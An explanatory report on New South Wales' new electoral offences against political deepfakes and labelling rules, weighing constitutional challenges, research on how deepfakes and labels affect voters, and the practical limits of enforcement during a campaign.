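Minnesota's ban is still in force. It makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election or nominating convention if the person knew it was a deepfake and intended to harm a candidate's reputation or influence the election, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X, Elon Musk's social media company, sued in April 2025. The court put X's constitutional claims on hold because an appeal in a related case was pending, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). FindLaw reports that in December Judge Laura Provinzino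 ruled that X lacked standing to bring its section 230 claim.

X has since amended its case, and the state's attorney general has asked the judge to dismiss it. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports his argument that X has still not shown a credible threat of prosecution. In the related case, an appeals court refused state legislator Mary Franson's request to suspend the ban in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) explains that she had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking. None of these rulings decided whether the Minnesota ban violates free speech.

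Section 189A would probably fail the American test. AB 2839 was narrower because it covered only content that a reasonable person would take as authentic, and it allowed labelled parody. Kohls's video would be harder to defend in a NSW campaign because his label would not by itself make it lawful. If speaking counts as an act, he would have to rely on section 190.

But the American test is much harder for a government to pass. The First Amendment gives individuals a right to free speech, and a law that singles out political content must usually survive strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that a less restrictive method would not work. Australian courts have no such rule for all laws about political content, and they reject an alternative that is clearly less effective. Mendez could treat fact-checking as an answer to deepfakes, while an Australian court might decide that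 a correction two days after the polls close is no substitute for a ban.

The two protections also have different aims. American courts protect even deliberate lies, with narrow exceptions such as fraud and defamation. The implied freedom exists to help voters make an informed choice, so a law against deceiving them may serve the same purpose. AB 2839 also punished content likely to harm a candidate but not flattering fakes, a defect that section 189A does not have on its face. An Australian challenger could still use *Kohls v Bonta* as a list of less restrictive alternatives, but the case is a poor guide to whether the challenge would succeed.

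### No challenge in New South Wales so far

Nobody appears to have challenged the NSW offences in court. Roth and Gotsis discuss the American cases in their April 2026 paper but mention no challenge in NSW, and the offences have yet to apply at a general election. A candidate or satirist with definite plans to publish a deepfake could ask the High Court to rule before the campaign. Otherwise, the courts may not consider the question until somebody is prosecuted and argues that the offence is invalid.

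A ruling before polling day would require an unusually fast case. *Hopper v Victoria* (2026) has a 2025 case number, and the High Court of Australia gave judgment in April 2026. The Court can move more quickly when an election is close. In *Babet*, it announced the result on 12 February 2025 and published its reasons in May, after the federal election. But *Babet* depended mainly on the text of the law. A case about section 189A might require evidence on how voters respond to labels, and Justice Steward suggested in *Hopper* that it might be better to send factual disputes of this kind to the Federal Court first.

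Parliament could also change the law while a case was under way. Gibson's *An urgent hearing of what became a ‘non-urgent case’* describes how, two weeks before the High Court hearing in the 2023 *Unions NSW* case, NSW repealed one of the two provisions that unions were challenging. The Court then declined to decide whether the repealed provision had been valid.

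## What is known about the effect of deepfakes and labels on voters

A court hearing a challenge to the depiction offence may want to know whether deepfakes mislead voters and whether a label is enough to prevent it. Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which a fake video often lowers people's opinion of the politician it shows, sometimes even when they doubt that it is real, and a label usually reduces belief in the video by a modest amount. Nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result of an election.

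### How common political deepfakes are

There is no reliable count of political deepfakes. The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database held 114 items when it launched in January 2024 and 2,201 by April 2026. Deepfakes have become easier to make, but the compilers also had two more years to find them, including old ones, so the increase does not measure how fast they are spreading. The database is also incomplete and omits most of the known Australian cases. Schonauer (2026), in *In Focus*, cites The Guardian's more recent figure of more than 1,000 English-language posts logged since the start of 2025 by the research lab that compiles the data.

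Resemble AI, a company that sells deepfake detection, gave the Parliamentary Research Service a count of 453 political incidents in 2025, out of 1,722 in total. Its published reports have different figures. The *Q3 2025 Deepfake Report* (2025) lists 482 political incidents and 2,031 in total for July to September alone, both higher than the counts for the whole year. *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026) puts the annual total at 1,567. The company may have removed duplicates or changed its method, although both reports describe their totals as unique incidents.

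According to the annual report, 81% of the incidents had coverage from only one news outlet each, so a slightly different search could have missed many of them. Many of the incidents also involve the same few people. TechRadar's *New report claims Trump is the most deepfaked US politician* describes an analysis in which Donald Trump accounted for 90 of the 156 incidents involving serving US officials. A rise in the global count may therefore reflect interest in Trump more than anything likely to happen in a NSW campaign.

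A better method is to collect ordinary posts and check how many contain AI-generated images. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues did this in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025), using 187,778 posts published on X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around polling day on the 28th. Their detection software classified 5.86% of the images as deepfakes, a term they used for any AI-generated image, including memes and edited logos. About half of the deepfakes were harmless or unrelated to politics. Politically harmful deepfakes received 0.12% of all views on X.

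However, realistic fabrications that resembled news pictures were an exception. They were less common than other deepfakes but drew more views than most political types. The software missed about 22% of the AI images in a test set, so the true share was probably somewhat higher than 5.86%. The study covered only still images on three platforms, which leaves out video, TikTok, Facebook and private messages.

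The timing of deepfakes matters in NSW because the offences will probably apply for only about 20 days. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, collected 231 deepfakes from around the 2024 US presidential election. They found that 149 of them appeared on six days in mid-August, shortly before the Democratic convention and about 11 weeks before the vote. A burst at the same point before the NSW election would fall outside the regulated period. But state campaigns have no equivalent of the mid-year American conventions, and their debates and launches usually come closer to polling day, so deepfakes may also appear later.

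### Deepfakes that do not try to deceive

*Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) sorts 70 deepfakes from the same American election into realistic attacks ("darkfakes"), realistic flattery ("glowfakes"), unrealistic attacks ("foefakes") and unrealistic flattery ("fanfakes"). The table also shows how the NSW offences would probably apply to each type during the regulated period, assuming that the item shows a recognisable politician performing an act and is not a cartoon.

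| Type | Example | Share of sample | Position in NSW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darkfake | A fabricated affair or illegal deal | 11.6% | Depiction offence |
| Glowfake | A powerful speech the politician never gave | 10.1% | Lawful with the politician's written consent and a label |
| Foefake | An opponent as Darth Vader | 34.8% | Depends on the section 190 defences |
| Fanfake | A candidate as a superhero | 43.5% | Lawful with written consent, otherwise depends on section 190 |

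Fanfakes were the largest group. Several used P'Nut, a squirrel famous on Instagram that animal control officers had put down, to rally support for Trump. These images could work without anyone believing that the squirrel had endorsed him. In NSW, a fan who posts a photorealistic video of their favourite candidate flying over Sydney Harbour is unlikely to have the candidate's written consent. Without it, the fan would need to rely on section 190 just as much as a hostile satirist would.

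Interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India for *Generative Propaganda* (2025) also suggest that people often use AI in politics to persuade others or distort a debate, without trying to deceive anyone about whether footage is real.

Wack and colleagues judged 78.3% of the American sample to be unrealistic, but they did not measure whether viewers were fooled. Some voters may take an absurd picture seriously, especially on a small screen. Even if the sample had been random, the 21.7% that could deceive would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The database would also omit any deepfake so convincing that nobody noticed it.

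Wack and colleagues found that people were no more likely to make darkfakes with newer AI tools than with traditional editing techniques. This supports the critics who say the NSW offences should cover cheapfakes too.

### What a fake video does to a politician's reputation

In a 2025 study, Viorela Dan tested deepfakes that falsely implicated politicians in scandals about sex, corruption or prejudice. Roth and Gotsis report that the videos caused "substantial reputational damage", but that a journalist's fact check could greatly reduce or even eliminate the damage. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Hameleers, van der Meer and Dobber, who varied how far a deepfake strayed from a politician's known positions. Implausible deepfakes harmed the politician's reputation more than plausible ones.

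That result is surprising if deepfakes do harm only by convincing people. A larger study by the same researchers and Marina Tulin, described in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), helps explain it. The researchers surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times over about a week in 2021. Some participants saw a genuine political speech. Others saw a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi, a senior Democrat, seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters, or one in which the moderate Dutch politician Sybrand Buma attacked immigrants.

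Viewers in both countries found the deepfakes much less believable than the real speeches, yet their opinion of the politician still fell. The fall was greatest among the politician's previous supporters. It had mostly disappeared by the end of the week. Fact checks made people even less likely to believe the videos, but did not restore their opinion of the politician.

This seems to contradict Dan's finding about fact checks. One possible explanation is that fact checks work by changing what people believe. A voter who thinks a bribery video is real loses a reason to think badly of the politician on learning that it is fake. But a voter who already suspects that the Pelosi video is fake learns little from a fact check, and the unpleasant impression remains. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different politicians and accusations.

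The Pelosi and Buma videos used voice actors and contained small visual glitches. Deepfakes made with current tools would probably be more convincing, and their harm might be larger or last longer. On the other hand, participants saw the videos in a survey, without the rebuttals, jokes and rival news of a real campaign.

If the damage from a deepfake fades within days rather than months, one released during early voting is more dangerous than one released in January, and a ban limited to the last weeks of the campaign covers the period when a ban is most useful.

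The finding that deepfakes can hurt a politician even when viewers disbelieve them is more awkward for NSW. A ban on labelled or obvious fakes that relied on this finding would protect politicians rather than voters, which is the weaker purpose in a constitutional case. An unflattering cartoon may also hurt a politician without deceiving anyone.

### Video compared with text

Deepfakes may not be much more persuasive than older kinds of falsehood. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) made new deepfakes with a professional actor and found them about as credible as the same misinformation in text or audio. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested how 443 people responded to invented political scandals presented as homemade deepfakes, synthetic audio or text. The deepfakes created false memories of the scandals and in some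 cases reduced participants' stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than simple text.

These results support the case for a truth in political advertising law, because they suggest that a false leaflet can do about as much damage as a deepfake. They are less decisive about social media, where a video may reach people who would never read the leaflet. An experiment that shows everyone the same falsehood in different forms cannot measure that difference in reach.

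### Whether people can recognise a deepfake

The need for labels depends on whether voters can recognise deepfakes for themselves. In a 2023 experiment, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people who watched one deepfake and four genuine videos without a warning were no more likely to notice anything odd than a control group who saw only genuine videos. When the researchers warned people that at least one video was fake, only 21.6% picked out the deepfake and nothing else, and nearly half wrongly selected more than one video.

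Deepfakes have improved since then. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a paper from August 2026, describes them as often indistinguishable from real videos. People also mistake real images for fakes. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real agency photograph or a matching AI image, and many participants thought the real photograph was synthetic.

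Voters who cannot see a technical flaw in a deepfake may still notice that the words are out of character, which is probably why most viewers doubted the Pelosi video. They lose that clue if the words are plausible. For example, a fake recording of a treasurer privately admitting that a budget cut will hurt hospitals would be much harder to reject than one of the treasurer praising a riot.

Some researchers have tried to teach people in advance how manipulation works so that they will resist it later, an approach known as inoculation or prebunking. In the study of Pelosi and Buma, one group read tips on questioning news sources and recognising invented stories before watching the video. The tips had almost no measurable effect. Longer training with examples and practice might work better, but short public warnings seem a weak substitute for telling voters which video is fake.

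### Whether labels reduce belief

The most useful evidence for the labelling offence comes from Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. In two experiments in late 2023, they showed each of 7,579 Americans a social media post with a misleading AI-generated image that had already circulated online. The post had either no label or one of several labels. After a distraction task, participants rated how much they believed the claim the image implied.

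Every label reduced belief, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A reduction of 0.25 would move a typical participant from the middle of the group to about the 40th percentile for belief. The effect varied somewhat with the label's wording.

| What the label conveyed | Change in belief, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
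| Generated with AI (first experiment) | −0.14 | −0.24 to −0.03 |
| Reviewed by fact-checkers and marked "False" (first experiment) | −0.23 | −0.33 to −0.12 |
| Altered, manipulated or fabricated (first experiment) | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.16 |
| Digitally altered and could mislead people (second experiment) | −0.28 | −0.38 to −0.18 |
| Generated with AI and could mislead people (second experiment) | −0.34 | −0.44 to −0.24 |

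Like the plain AI label, the statement that section 189B requires tells voters how a picture was made but not that it might mislead them. The phrase "digitally generated electoral material" does not mention AI, and some voters may assume that it refers to any picture edited on a computer. The experiments suggest that adding a warning would have a stronger effect, but a warning would be unfair to harmless material, such as an AI-generated picture of what a proposed railway station might look like.

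Labels that mentioned only AI also had little effect on whether participants said they would share, like or comment on the post. A labelled video might therefore spread about as widely as an unlabelled one, with somewhat fewer viewers believing it.

Labels also reduce belief outside the United States. For *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each in April 2025, half with AI images and half with real photographs. An "AI-generated" label reduced the perceived authenticity of AI images by 0.27 standard deviations, and a "Misleading" label had almost the same effect. The participants were not typical voters, as their average age was 31 and only 3% were right-wing. But *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar reduction for labelled text in a nationally representative British sample,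 although the labels had few wider effects.

The larger studies of images all found that labels reduced belief, but at least one experiment had a contrary result. The Debrief reports that in this experiment, with more than 400 people, AI labels made false science posts more credible and correct ones less credible. Perhaps some participants regarded AI as an authority on science. Voters seem less likely to regard it that way when the label is on a video of a politician taking a bribe.

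### What a label leaves behind

The depiction offence bans a realistic fake confession by a party leader even if it is clearly labelled. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested a very similar case in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, they showed a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. The video influenced participants even when they had first seen a warning that it was a deepfake.

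The warning in these experiments came before the video and referred to it specifically. NSW law would allow a less noticeable statement, perhaps a short caption at the end, which could well have less effect. People may also forget where a picture came from. Adena and colleagues found that participants were poor at recalling the origin of a photograph, and that labels did little to correct mistaken ideas about it.

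The state could use this evidence to answer the argument that section 189B makes section 189A unnecessary. The evidence supports a ban on realistic deepfake confessions even when they are labelled, but not a ban on videos of impossible events, such as the premier riding a dragon, because the participants judged videos of things that could have happened. A challenger could also point out that the experiments compare a warning with no warning, and that nobody has measured how much a ban reduces the number of voters who see a video.

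Labels seem to have even less effect on arguments than on depictions of events. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants were told that an AI model had written it, that a human expert had written it, or nothing about its author. On average, support for the policy rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made no significant difference, although 94.6% of the people who received it believed it. The data do not rule out an effect of up to about two points in either direction.

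The two results are compatible. People who learn that AI made a photograph of a crowded hospital have good reason to doubt that the scene happened, but they have little reason to reject an argument for more hospital funding just because AI wrote it. An AI-generated advertisement can contain a spoken argument as well as pictures, and the NSW label may not make that argument less persuasive.

Labels can also hurt honest campaigns. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labelling AI images in political news posts made its 11,044 participants less willing to believe and share the posts, even when the claims were true. Another study, described in HGI's *AI labels in practice*, asked 1,342 people to judge whether statements beside real and AI-generated images were true. Participants tended to rely on whether there was a label, and the labels did not make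 them pay more attention to the claim itself.

A residents' group that illustrates a true story about a hospital closure with an AI picture would therefore lose some credibility by obeying section 189B. It could avoid this by using a real photograph, which would probably be good for voters. But a real photograph is not always available, for instance when the story concerns abuse in a private home or a meeting that nobody filmed.

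### Whether unlabelled material becomes more believable

If voters get used to seeing labels on AI material, they may assume anything without a label is real. Pawelczyk and colleagues call this the implied authenticity effect. In their experiment, people in the label groups saw labels on only three of the six AI images. Seeing a label raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled pictures by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the direct effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

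The effect could help or harm voters, depending on which pictures gain credibility. If only real photographs do, the labels are helping people tell them apart from AI images. In the German study, real photographs gained a statistically significant amount. Unlabelled AI images gained about half as much, which could have been chance, and the sample was too small to show whether the two gains differed.

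Labelling in NSW will certainly be incomplete. A party with lawyers will probably comply, but an anonymous account trying to pass off a fake confession as real will not. Cheapfakes, such as slowed-down footage of the premier, do not need a label. A voter who has seen several labelled advertisements might trust that footage slightly more because it has no label. The measured effect is small, but it applies to every unlabelled picture a voter sees.

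### Evidence from real elections

The Australian Electoral Commission says there has been no evidence so far that AI in election communication determined a result. Roth and Gotsis report that a 2024 study by Łabuz and Nehring looked at deepfakes from 11 countries with elections or campaigns under way in 2023 and found none that had a decisive impact on an election. Łabuz and Nehring added that this did not mean there was no effect at all, and saw signs that deepfakes were already undermining trust in information, politics and the media.

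A moderate effect would be very difficult to detect. A typical opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. To detect a one-point change reliably, researchers would need two random samples of nearly 40,000 people each, one before the deepfake and one after. Even then, they could not easily separate the deepfake's effect from that of everything else that happened in between, including the candidate's denial and the news coverage. Asking voters would not help much, because people often do not know what influenced them.

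Even a small effect could matter. Ray argued in 2021 that a deepfake aimed at a marginal seat might need to sway as few as 100 voters to change the result. This is a good reason for caution, but it applies equally to false leaflets and misleading phone calls.

In the last days of the 2025 Irish presidential election campaign, a deepfake news report showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing, and said that the election was cancelled and another candidate had won by default. Connolly condemned the video on 22 October, two days before the vote, and complained to the platforms and to Ireland's Electoral Commission. Some platforms removed it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, counted 172 instances of misinformation and disinformation in the six weeks before polling day, only some of which were deepfake reports.

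Connolly won, so the deepfake did not change the winner, but nobody knows whether it kept some of her supporters at home. The false claim that she had withdrawn was easy to correct, because she only had to say that she was still running. A deepfake of a candidate admitting to an affair would be harder to rebut, because a guilty candidate would also deny it.

In NSW, a video like this would breach section 189A if speaking counts as an act. It would probably do so even on the narrowest reading of section 190, because telling people that an election is not going ahead misleads them about casting a vote, not just about whom to support.

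The Senate committee on AI noted in 2024 that early deepfakes can shape opinions of a candidate, late ones can confuse people about how or whether to vote, and those released after polling day can support false claims of fraud. The NSW offences apply only until voting closes, so anyone who waited until the count to publish a fake video of officials shredding ballot papers would break neither section.

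Deepfakes are now an ordinary part of some campaigns. The fact-checking agency Agência Lupa and the university FAAP found at least 40 AI-generated political videos and images that went viral in Brazil between February and June 2026, according to an incident summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026). Detection tools often failed to identify them. These appeared before the official campaign began, which is another reason to doubt that a ban of about 20 days covers most of the problem.

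In the United States, political parties sometimes make deepfakes themselves. OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026) reports that the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, used realistic deepfake advertisements that misrepresented candidates. Both summaries say that deepfakes misled or deceived voters, but neither estimates how many votes changed. The American case is encouraging for the NSW approach in one respect, because a criminal offence is more likely to deter a party committee, which has a name, an address and a reputation, than an anonymous account overseas.

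### Real footage dismissed as fake

Deepfakes can also help politicians who have something to hide. Once the public knows that AI can fabricate a convincing video, a politician caught on a genuine video can claim it is a deepfake. Scholars call this advantage the liar's dividend.

People do claim that real material is fake. In January 2021 some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that a video in which he conceded the 2020 election was a deepfake, although he had posted it himself. In Britain, claims that Reform UK had fielded fake candidates spread after the party published campaign material that looked AI-generated (Recorded Future, 2024). The suspicion in that case harmed the party and its real candidates rather than helping anyone escape blame.

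The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database contains only 13 false accusations of this kind. But the compilers mainly look for fakes, so they have probably missed many false denials, especially in local politics.

The experiments show that the conditions exist for a liar's dividend, in which a guilty politician saves votes by denying a real recording. In the 2023 detection study, a general warning seemed to make people suspicious of genuine videos too. Adena and colleagues found that people who thought a news image was AI-generated rated the outlet's quality about ten percentage points lower, even when the photograph was authentic. These studies measured suspicion of news and video in general, so they do not show how many votes such a denial would save.

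The NSW offences could both weaken and strengthen the liar's dividend. If labels make unlabelled real photographs slightly more credible, as the German experiment suggests, a false denial becomes a little harder to believe. But the offences also make the denial sound more serious. A minister filmed taking cash could complain to the Electoral Commission that the footage is an illegal deepfake, and voters might hear about the complaint before anyone establishes that the video is genuine.

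## Whether the law can be enforced during a campaign

If a minister complains in the last week of a campaign that damaging footage is an illegal deepfake, the NSW Electoral Commission has a few days at most to find out whether that is true. A prosecution would take far longer. The Commission can ask the Supreme Court for an urgent injunction, but it appears to have no power of its own to order that a video be taken offline.

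The table lists the main responses to a political deepfake in NSW.

| Response | Who decides | Possible before polling day? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary removal | The platform | Yes, sometimes within hours |
| Caution or penalty notice | The Electoral Commission | Yes, if it can identify the publisher |
| Confiscation of a poster | The Electoral Commissioner or the police | Yes |
| Injunction | The Supreme Court, if the Commission applies | Yes, if the Commission moves fast |
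| Conviction | The Local Court or the Supreme Court | Very unlikely |
| Order for a new election | The Supreme Court, sitting as the Court of Disputed Returns | No |

### From a voter's report to a charge

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 an anonymous account posts the fake video of the premier confessing to a bribe. Early voting will probably open that Saturday, and voting will end a week later. A voter who doubts the video can report it to the platform and to the Commission. Sections 189A and 189B set no deadline for the Commission to respond.

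Section 258 of the Electoral Act lets the Commission use its investigative powers under the state's political funding law for electoral offences. AustLII's October 2024 list of provisions still includes that section. These powers suit an inquiry into a party or a printing firm, which has an office and keeps records, but are much less useful against an account with a made-up name.

The bill that NSW Parliament received in March 2026 introduced the rule that a prosecution needs the Electoral Commission's consent. The explanatory note refers instead to the Electoral Commissioner, a single official. The Commission has three members: the Commissioner, a former judge who chairs it, and a person with financial or audit skills. The discrepancy should make little difference to how quickly consent can be given because, under the 2017 text of the Act, the Commission can meet by telephone, pass a resolution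 by circulating papers, or delegate its functions to the Commissioner.

Before the 2026 Act, other people could bring a prosecution too. The consent rule stops a party from charging its opponent in the last week to get a headline. It also stops a candidate targeted by a deepfake from starting a prosecution alone if the Commission is slow or unconvinced. The Commission must by law avoid unfair bias and does not take directions from the minister, which is important when the video depicts the premier.

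The NSW Electoral Commission's *Penalty notice and caution procedures* cover two milder responses. A caution is a warning, and a penalty notice is a fine that the recipient can pay without going to court. Inspectors can issue penalty notices only for offences that the regulations list for that purpose. A notice would suit a local campaign that forgot to label a picture. But paying the fine settles the alleged offence without requiring anyone to take the picture down.

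The Commission must have had few opportunities to use the new offences so far, because they can apply only during a by-election until the writs for the 2027 election are issued.

### Proving that AI was used

The prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that AI generated a substantial part of the material or altered it significantly. If a video shows the premier confessing to something, the premier can testify that the confession never happened, but that shows only that the video is false. Someone could have made it without AI, using an impersonator and ordinary editing software, and then neither offence would apply.

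Detection software may help, but a court would have reason to be cautious. In a March 2026 report summarised by Roth and Gotsis, the UK government said these tools were still at an early stage of development. Developers lack good training data and measure accuracy in inconsistent ways, and some claim high accuracy without independent evaluation. A magistrate would want to know how often a tool mistakes genuine footage for a deepfake, especially after a platform has compressed the file, but the only figure available might be the vendor's own.

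An invisible watermark would be firmer evidence. It is a pattern, readable by software but not visible to people, that the developer of an AI system embeds in everything the system produces. Roth and Gotsis note that watermarking depends on developers' cooperation or on regulation, and that a motivated person can degrade the watermark. Material without a watermark may therefore still have been made with AI. A watermark does show that AI was involved, but the prosecution may still have to prove that AI changed the material significantly.

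The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way. The NSW offences do not require these marks, but investigators could benefit if companies used them worldwide.

The best evidence, such as prompts, drafts or a receipt from an AI service, is probably on the publisher's computer. Investigators can get it only after they find the publisher.

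A label can also help the prosecution. A satirist who labels a video of the premier "digitally generated electoral material" has more or less admitted that AI made it, so the prosecution no longer needs an expert to prove that. The satirist may still have a defence under section 190. Somebody who wants to deceive voters will leave the label off, so the depiction offence is easiest to prove against the people least likely to mislead anyone.

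### Anonymous and overseas publishers

An anonymous deepfake may also breach section 186, which requires electoral material to show the name and address of the person responsible. That charge would be simpler to prove, because the prosecution would not have to show that AI was used or that the premier never confessed. It might fail for an unpaid post, though. Section 188 deals specifically with internet advertisements and covers only paid ones, so a defendant could argue that Parliament did not mean section 186 to cover everything else online.

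Prosecutors must identify a defendant before they can bring either charge. The platform may have the user's email address, phone number or a record of where they logged in, but a foreign company may take weeks to hand these over. The account holder may also have given false details.

NSW criminal law can apply to conduct overseas that has an effect in the state, so a foreigner who posts a deepfake from abroad may commit the offence. Bringing that person to trial would be difficult, because Australian extradition law generally requires an offence with a maximum penalty of at least 12 months in prison, and the maximum for the deepfake offences is six months. Raising the maximum would remove that obstacle, but it would also worsen the constitutional problem with the prison term, and few governments would be eager to extradite someone for posting a video on Facebook.

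The threat of a NSW prison sentence is unlikely to deter foreign operators like those who used an AI version of Pauline Hanson in early 2026, because they may never visit Australia. Losing their accounts or advertising income might deter them. The offences are a more serious threat to parties, candidates and local campaigners, whom the Commission can find easily and who will still be around after the election.

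### How long a case would take

The Act allows three years to start a prosecution, so the Commission could charge the publisher of the fake confession as late as the end of February 2030. The Local Court or the Supreme Court would hear the case without a jury. According to the text that NSW Parliament passed in 2017, the Local Court cannot impose a fine above 200 penalty units ($22,000), so only the Supreme Court could impose the full $33,000 fine on a company for the depiction offence.

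A contested criminal case usually takes months, even in the Local Court. A defendant could make it last much longer by arguing that section 189A breaches the implied freedom of political communication.

Disputes about electoral enforcement in NSW can last for years. NSW Parliament's *Submission to the inquiry into the NSW Electoral Commission administration* (2025) contains the Commission's evidence to an inquiry into how it had handled donation reporting in the district of Kogarah between 2014 and 2016. That is an extreme example, and a donations case involves more paperwork than a case about a single video. Still, a voter who reports a deepfake in March is unlikely to see a verdict until well after the winner takes office.

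A late conviction does not help the candidate who lost, but it can still be worthwhile. Party officials who know they could be in court a year after the election have a reason to check their material before they publish it.

That candidate could ask the Court of Disputed Returns for a new election. A candidate, a voter or the Electoral Commissioner can file a petition, with a $250 deposit, within 40 days of the return of the writ. Nobody can appeal against the court's decision. The court can declare an election void because of "illegal practices", which presumably include breaches of the deepfake offences. However, unless the winner was guilty of bribery or of interfering with the right to vote, the court can do so only if it is satisfied that the illegal practice was likely to have affected the result and that a new election is just.

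It would be extremely hard to show that a deepfake affected an election result, because researchers can rarely isolate the effect of one video. The best chance would be in a district decided by a handful of votes, with a fake that misled people about whether or how to vote.

### Removing a deepfake before people vote

The Act is strongest against printed material. Under section 204, the Electoral Commissioner or any police officer can remove and confiscate a poster that breaches the offence provisions for the regulated period, and the police can use reasonable force. Those provisions include the deepfake offences, so a fake photograph of a candidate on a telegraph pole could be removed within an hour.

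Nobody may hand out leaflets or other electoral material in a public place on election day unless the Commissioner has registered it, and the 2026 bill extended this rule to the area within 100 metres of an early voting centre. Registration gives the Commissioner a chance to see a deepfake before voters do. But the grounds for refusing registration refer to older rules about electoral material, and the 2026 amendments did not add the deepfake offences to those grounds. The Commissioner might therefore have to register a leaflet that contains an illegal deepfake, even though registration is no defence to a prosecution for distributing it.

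The Act appears to give the Commission no comparable power over online material. Nathan Hagarty told NSW Parliament in March 2026 that "most importantly" the bill would strengthen the Commission's enforcement powers. It raised some penalties and let officials give more kinds of directions at voting centres. The explanatory note lists each change, and none is a power to order a website or platform to remove a deepfake.

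The Commission would have to go to court instead. Section 10 of the Act lets the Commission, but not candidates, apply to the Supreme Court for "injunctions, declarations or other orders" to ensure compliance. NSW Parliament's explanatory note to the 2017 bill lists this power among the main changes to the previous law.

An injunction is much better suited to a campaign than a prosecution, because the court can make a temporary order without deciding whether anyone is guilty. The Commission would normally have to show that it had a serious case and that leaving the video up would probably do more harm than taking it down. That is easier than proving beyond reasonable doubt that AI made the video. Anyone who disobeyed the order would be in contempt of court.

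Courts can handle such applications very quickly. *Public administration*, a case note in the Queensland Law Society's magazine, *QLS Proctor*, describes how the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC) sought an urgent injunction against Craig Kelly, then a federal MP, on the eve of the 2022 election. The AEC alleged that the authorisation details on a sign could not be read from a distance. The judgment is dated 20 May 2022, the day before the vote.

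But a deepfake case would be harder than Kelly's. The AEC knew whose sign it was, and the judge could look at the lettering. With the fake confession, the Commission might not know whom to sue, and it would need evidence of what the premier had really done.

A judge might also hesitate to suppress political material just before an election. In *Australian Broadcasting Corporation v O'Neill* (2006), a defamation case, the High Court stressed that courts should be cautious about restraining publication before a trial. If a video showed a minister taking money and the minister really had taken it, an injunction would hide the truth from voters until after they had voted.

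With luck, the Commission might receive reports of the fake confession on Tuesday 2 March, question the premier's office and examine the video on Wednesday, apply to the court on Thursday and get an order on Friday, just before early voting is likely to start. By then the video would have been online for four days, and other people might have saved it and posted copies. The order would bind only the people and companies it named, so the Commission might have to return to court over copies posted by others.

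A letter from the Commission to the platform might work sooner. Once the Commission has explained why a video is fake, the platform can no longer easily claim it could not have known. The maximum fine is tiny for a large technology company, but many companies would rather remove one video than argue with an electoral authority.

The Commission could probably also warn voters that it was taking action over the fake confession, because the 2026 bill widened its power to disclose information about regulatory action when disclosure is in the public interest. A premature announcement could be as damaging as a mistaken injunction, so the Commission would first need to be confident that the video was fake.

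General warnings are safer, because they do not require a ruling on any particular video. The Commission ran a campaign called "Stop and Consider" before the 2023 state election. Roth and Gotsis also cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang, Kim and Scott in which some participants read about deepfakes and others played a game that involved spotting them. Both groups later found a political deepfake less credible than did people who had received no preparation. In the study of the Pelosi and Buma videos, by contrast, short tips on questioning the news had almost no effect. The preparation in the 2025 experiment may have worked better because it dealt specifically with deepfakes.

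### South Australia's narrower offence

South Australia was the only other Australian jurisdiction with a deepfake offence in its electoral law when Roth and Gotsis published their paper in April 2026. Its section 115B applies only to advertisements and carries only fines.

The narrower law should be easier to enforce because advertisers often have a known name, a bank account and a campaign manager who can be contacted. In NSW, anyone can complain about any realistic AI video of a politician that might influence a vote, including a teenager's joke. The Commission could spend much of a three-week campaign reviewing jokes. But a fabricated confession that spreads through ordinary posts may not be an "advertisement", in which case section 115B would not cover it.

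In South Australia, a deepfake advertisement that also contains a false statement of fact can go through the state's established process for misleading advertisements. The NSW Commission has no such process, so it has had less practice making this kind of decision quickly.

South Australia's election of 21 March 2026 was the state's first general election under section 115B. In their account of the section, published about a month later, Roth and Gotsis describe no complaint or prosecution under it. This is very weak evidence that the law worked, because a month is too short for most prosecutions and a party that abandons a deepfake on its lawyer's advice leaves no public record. The fines are small enough that a major party could treat one as a campaign expense, so any deterrent effect probably comes from the embarrassment.

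### Laws that allow faster action

Some other countries let officials act first and leave any court case for later.

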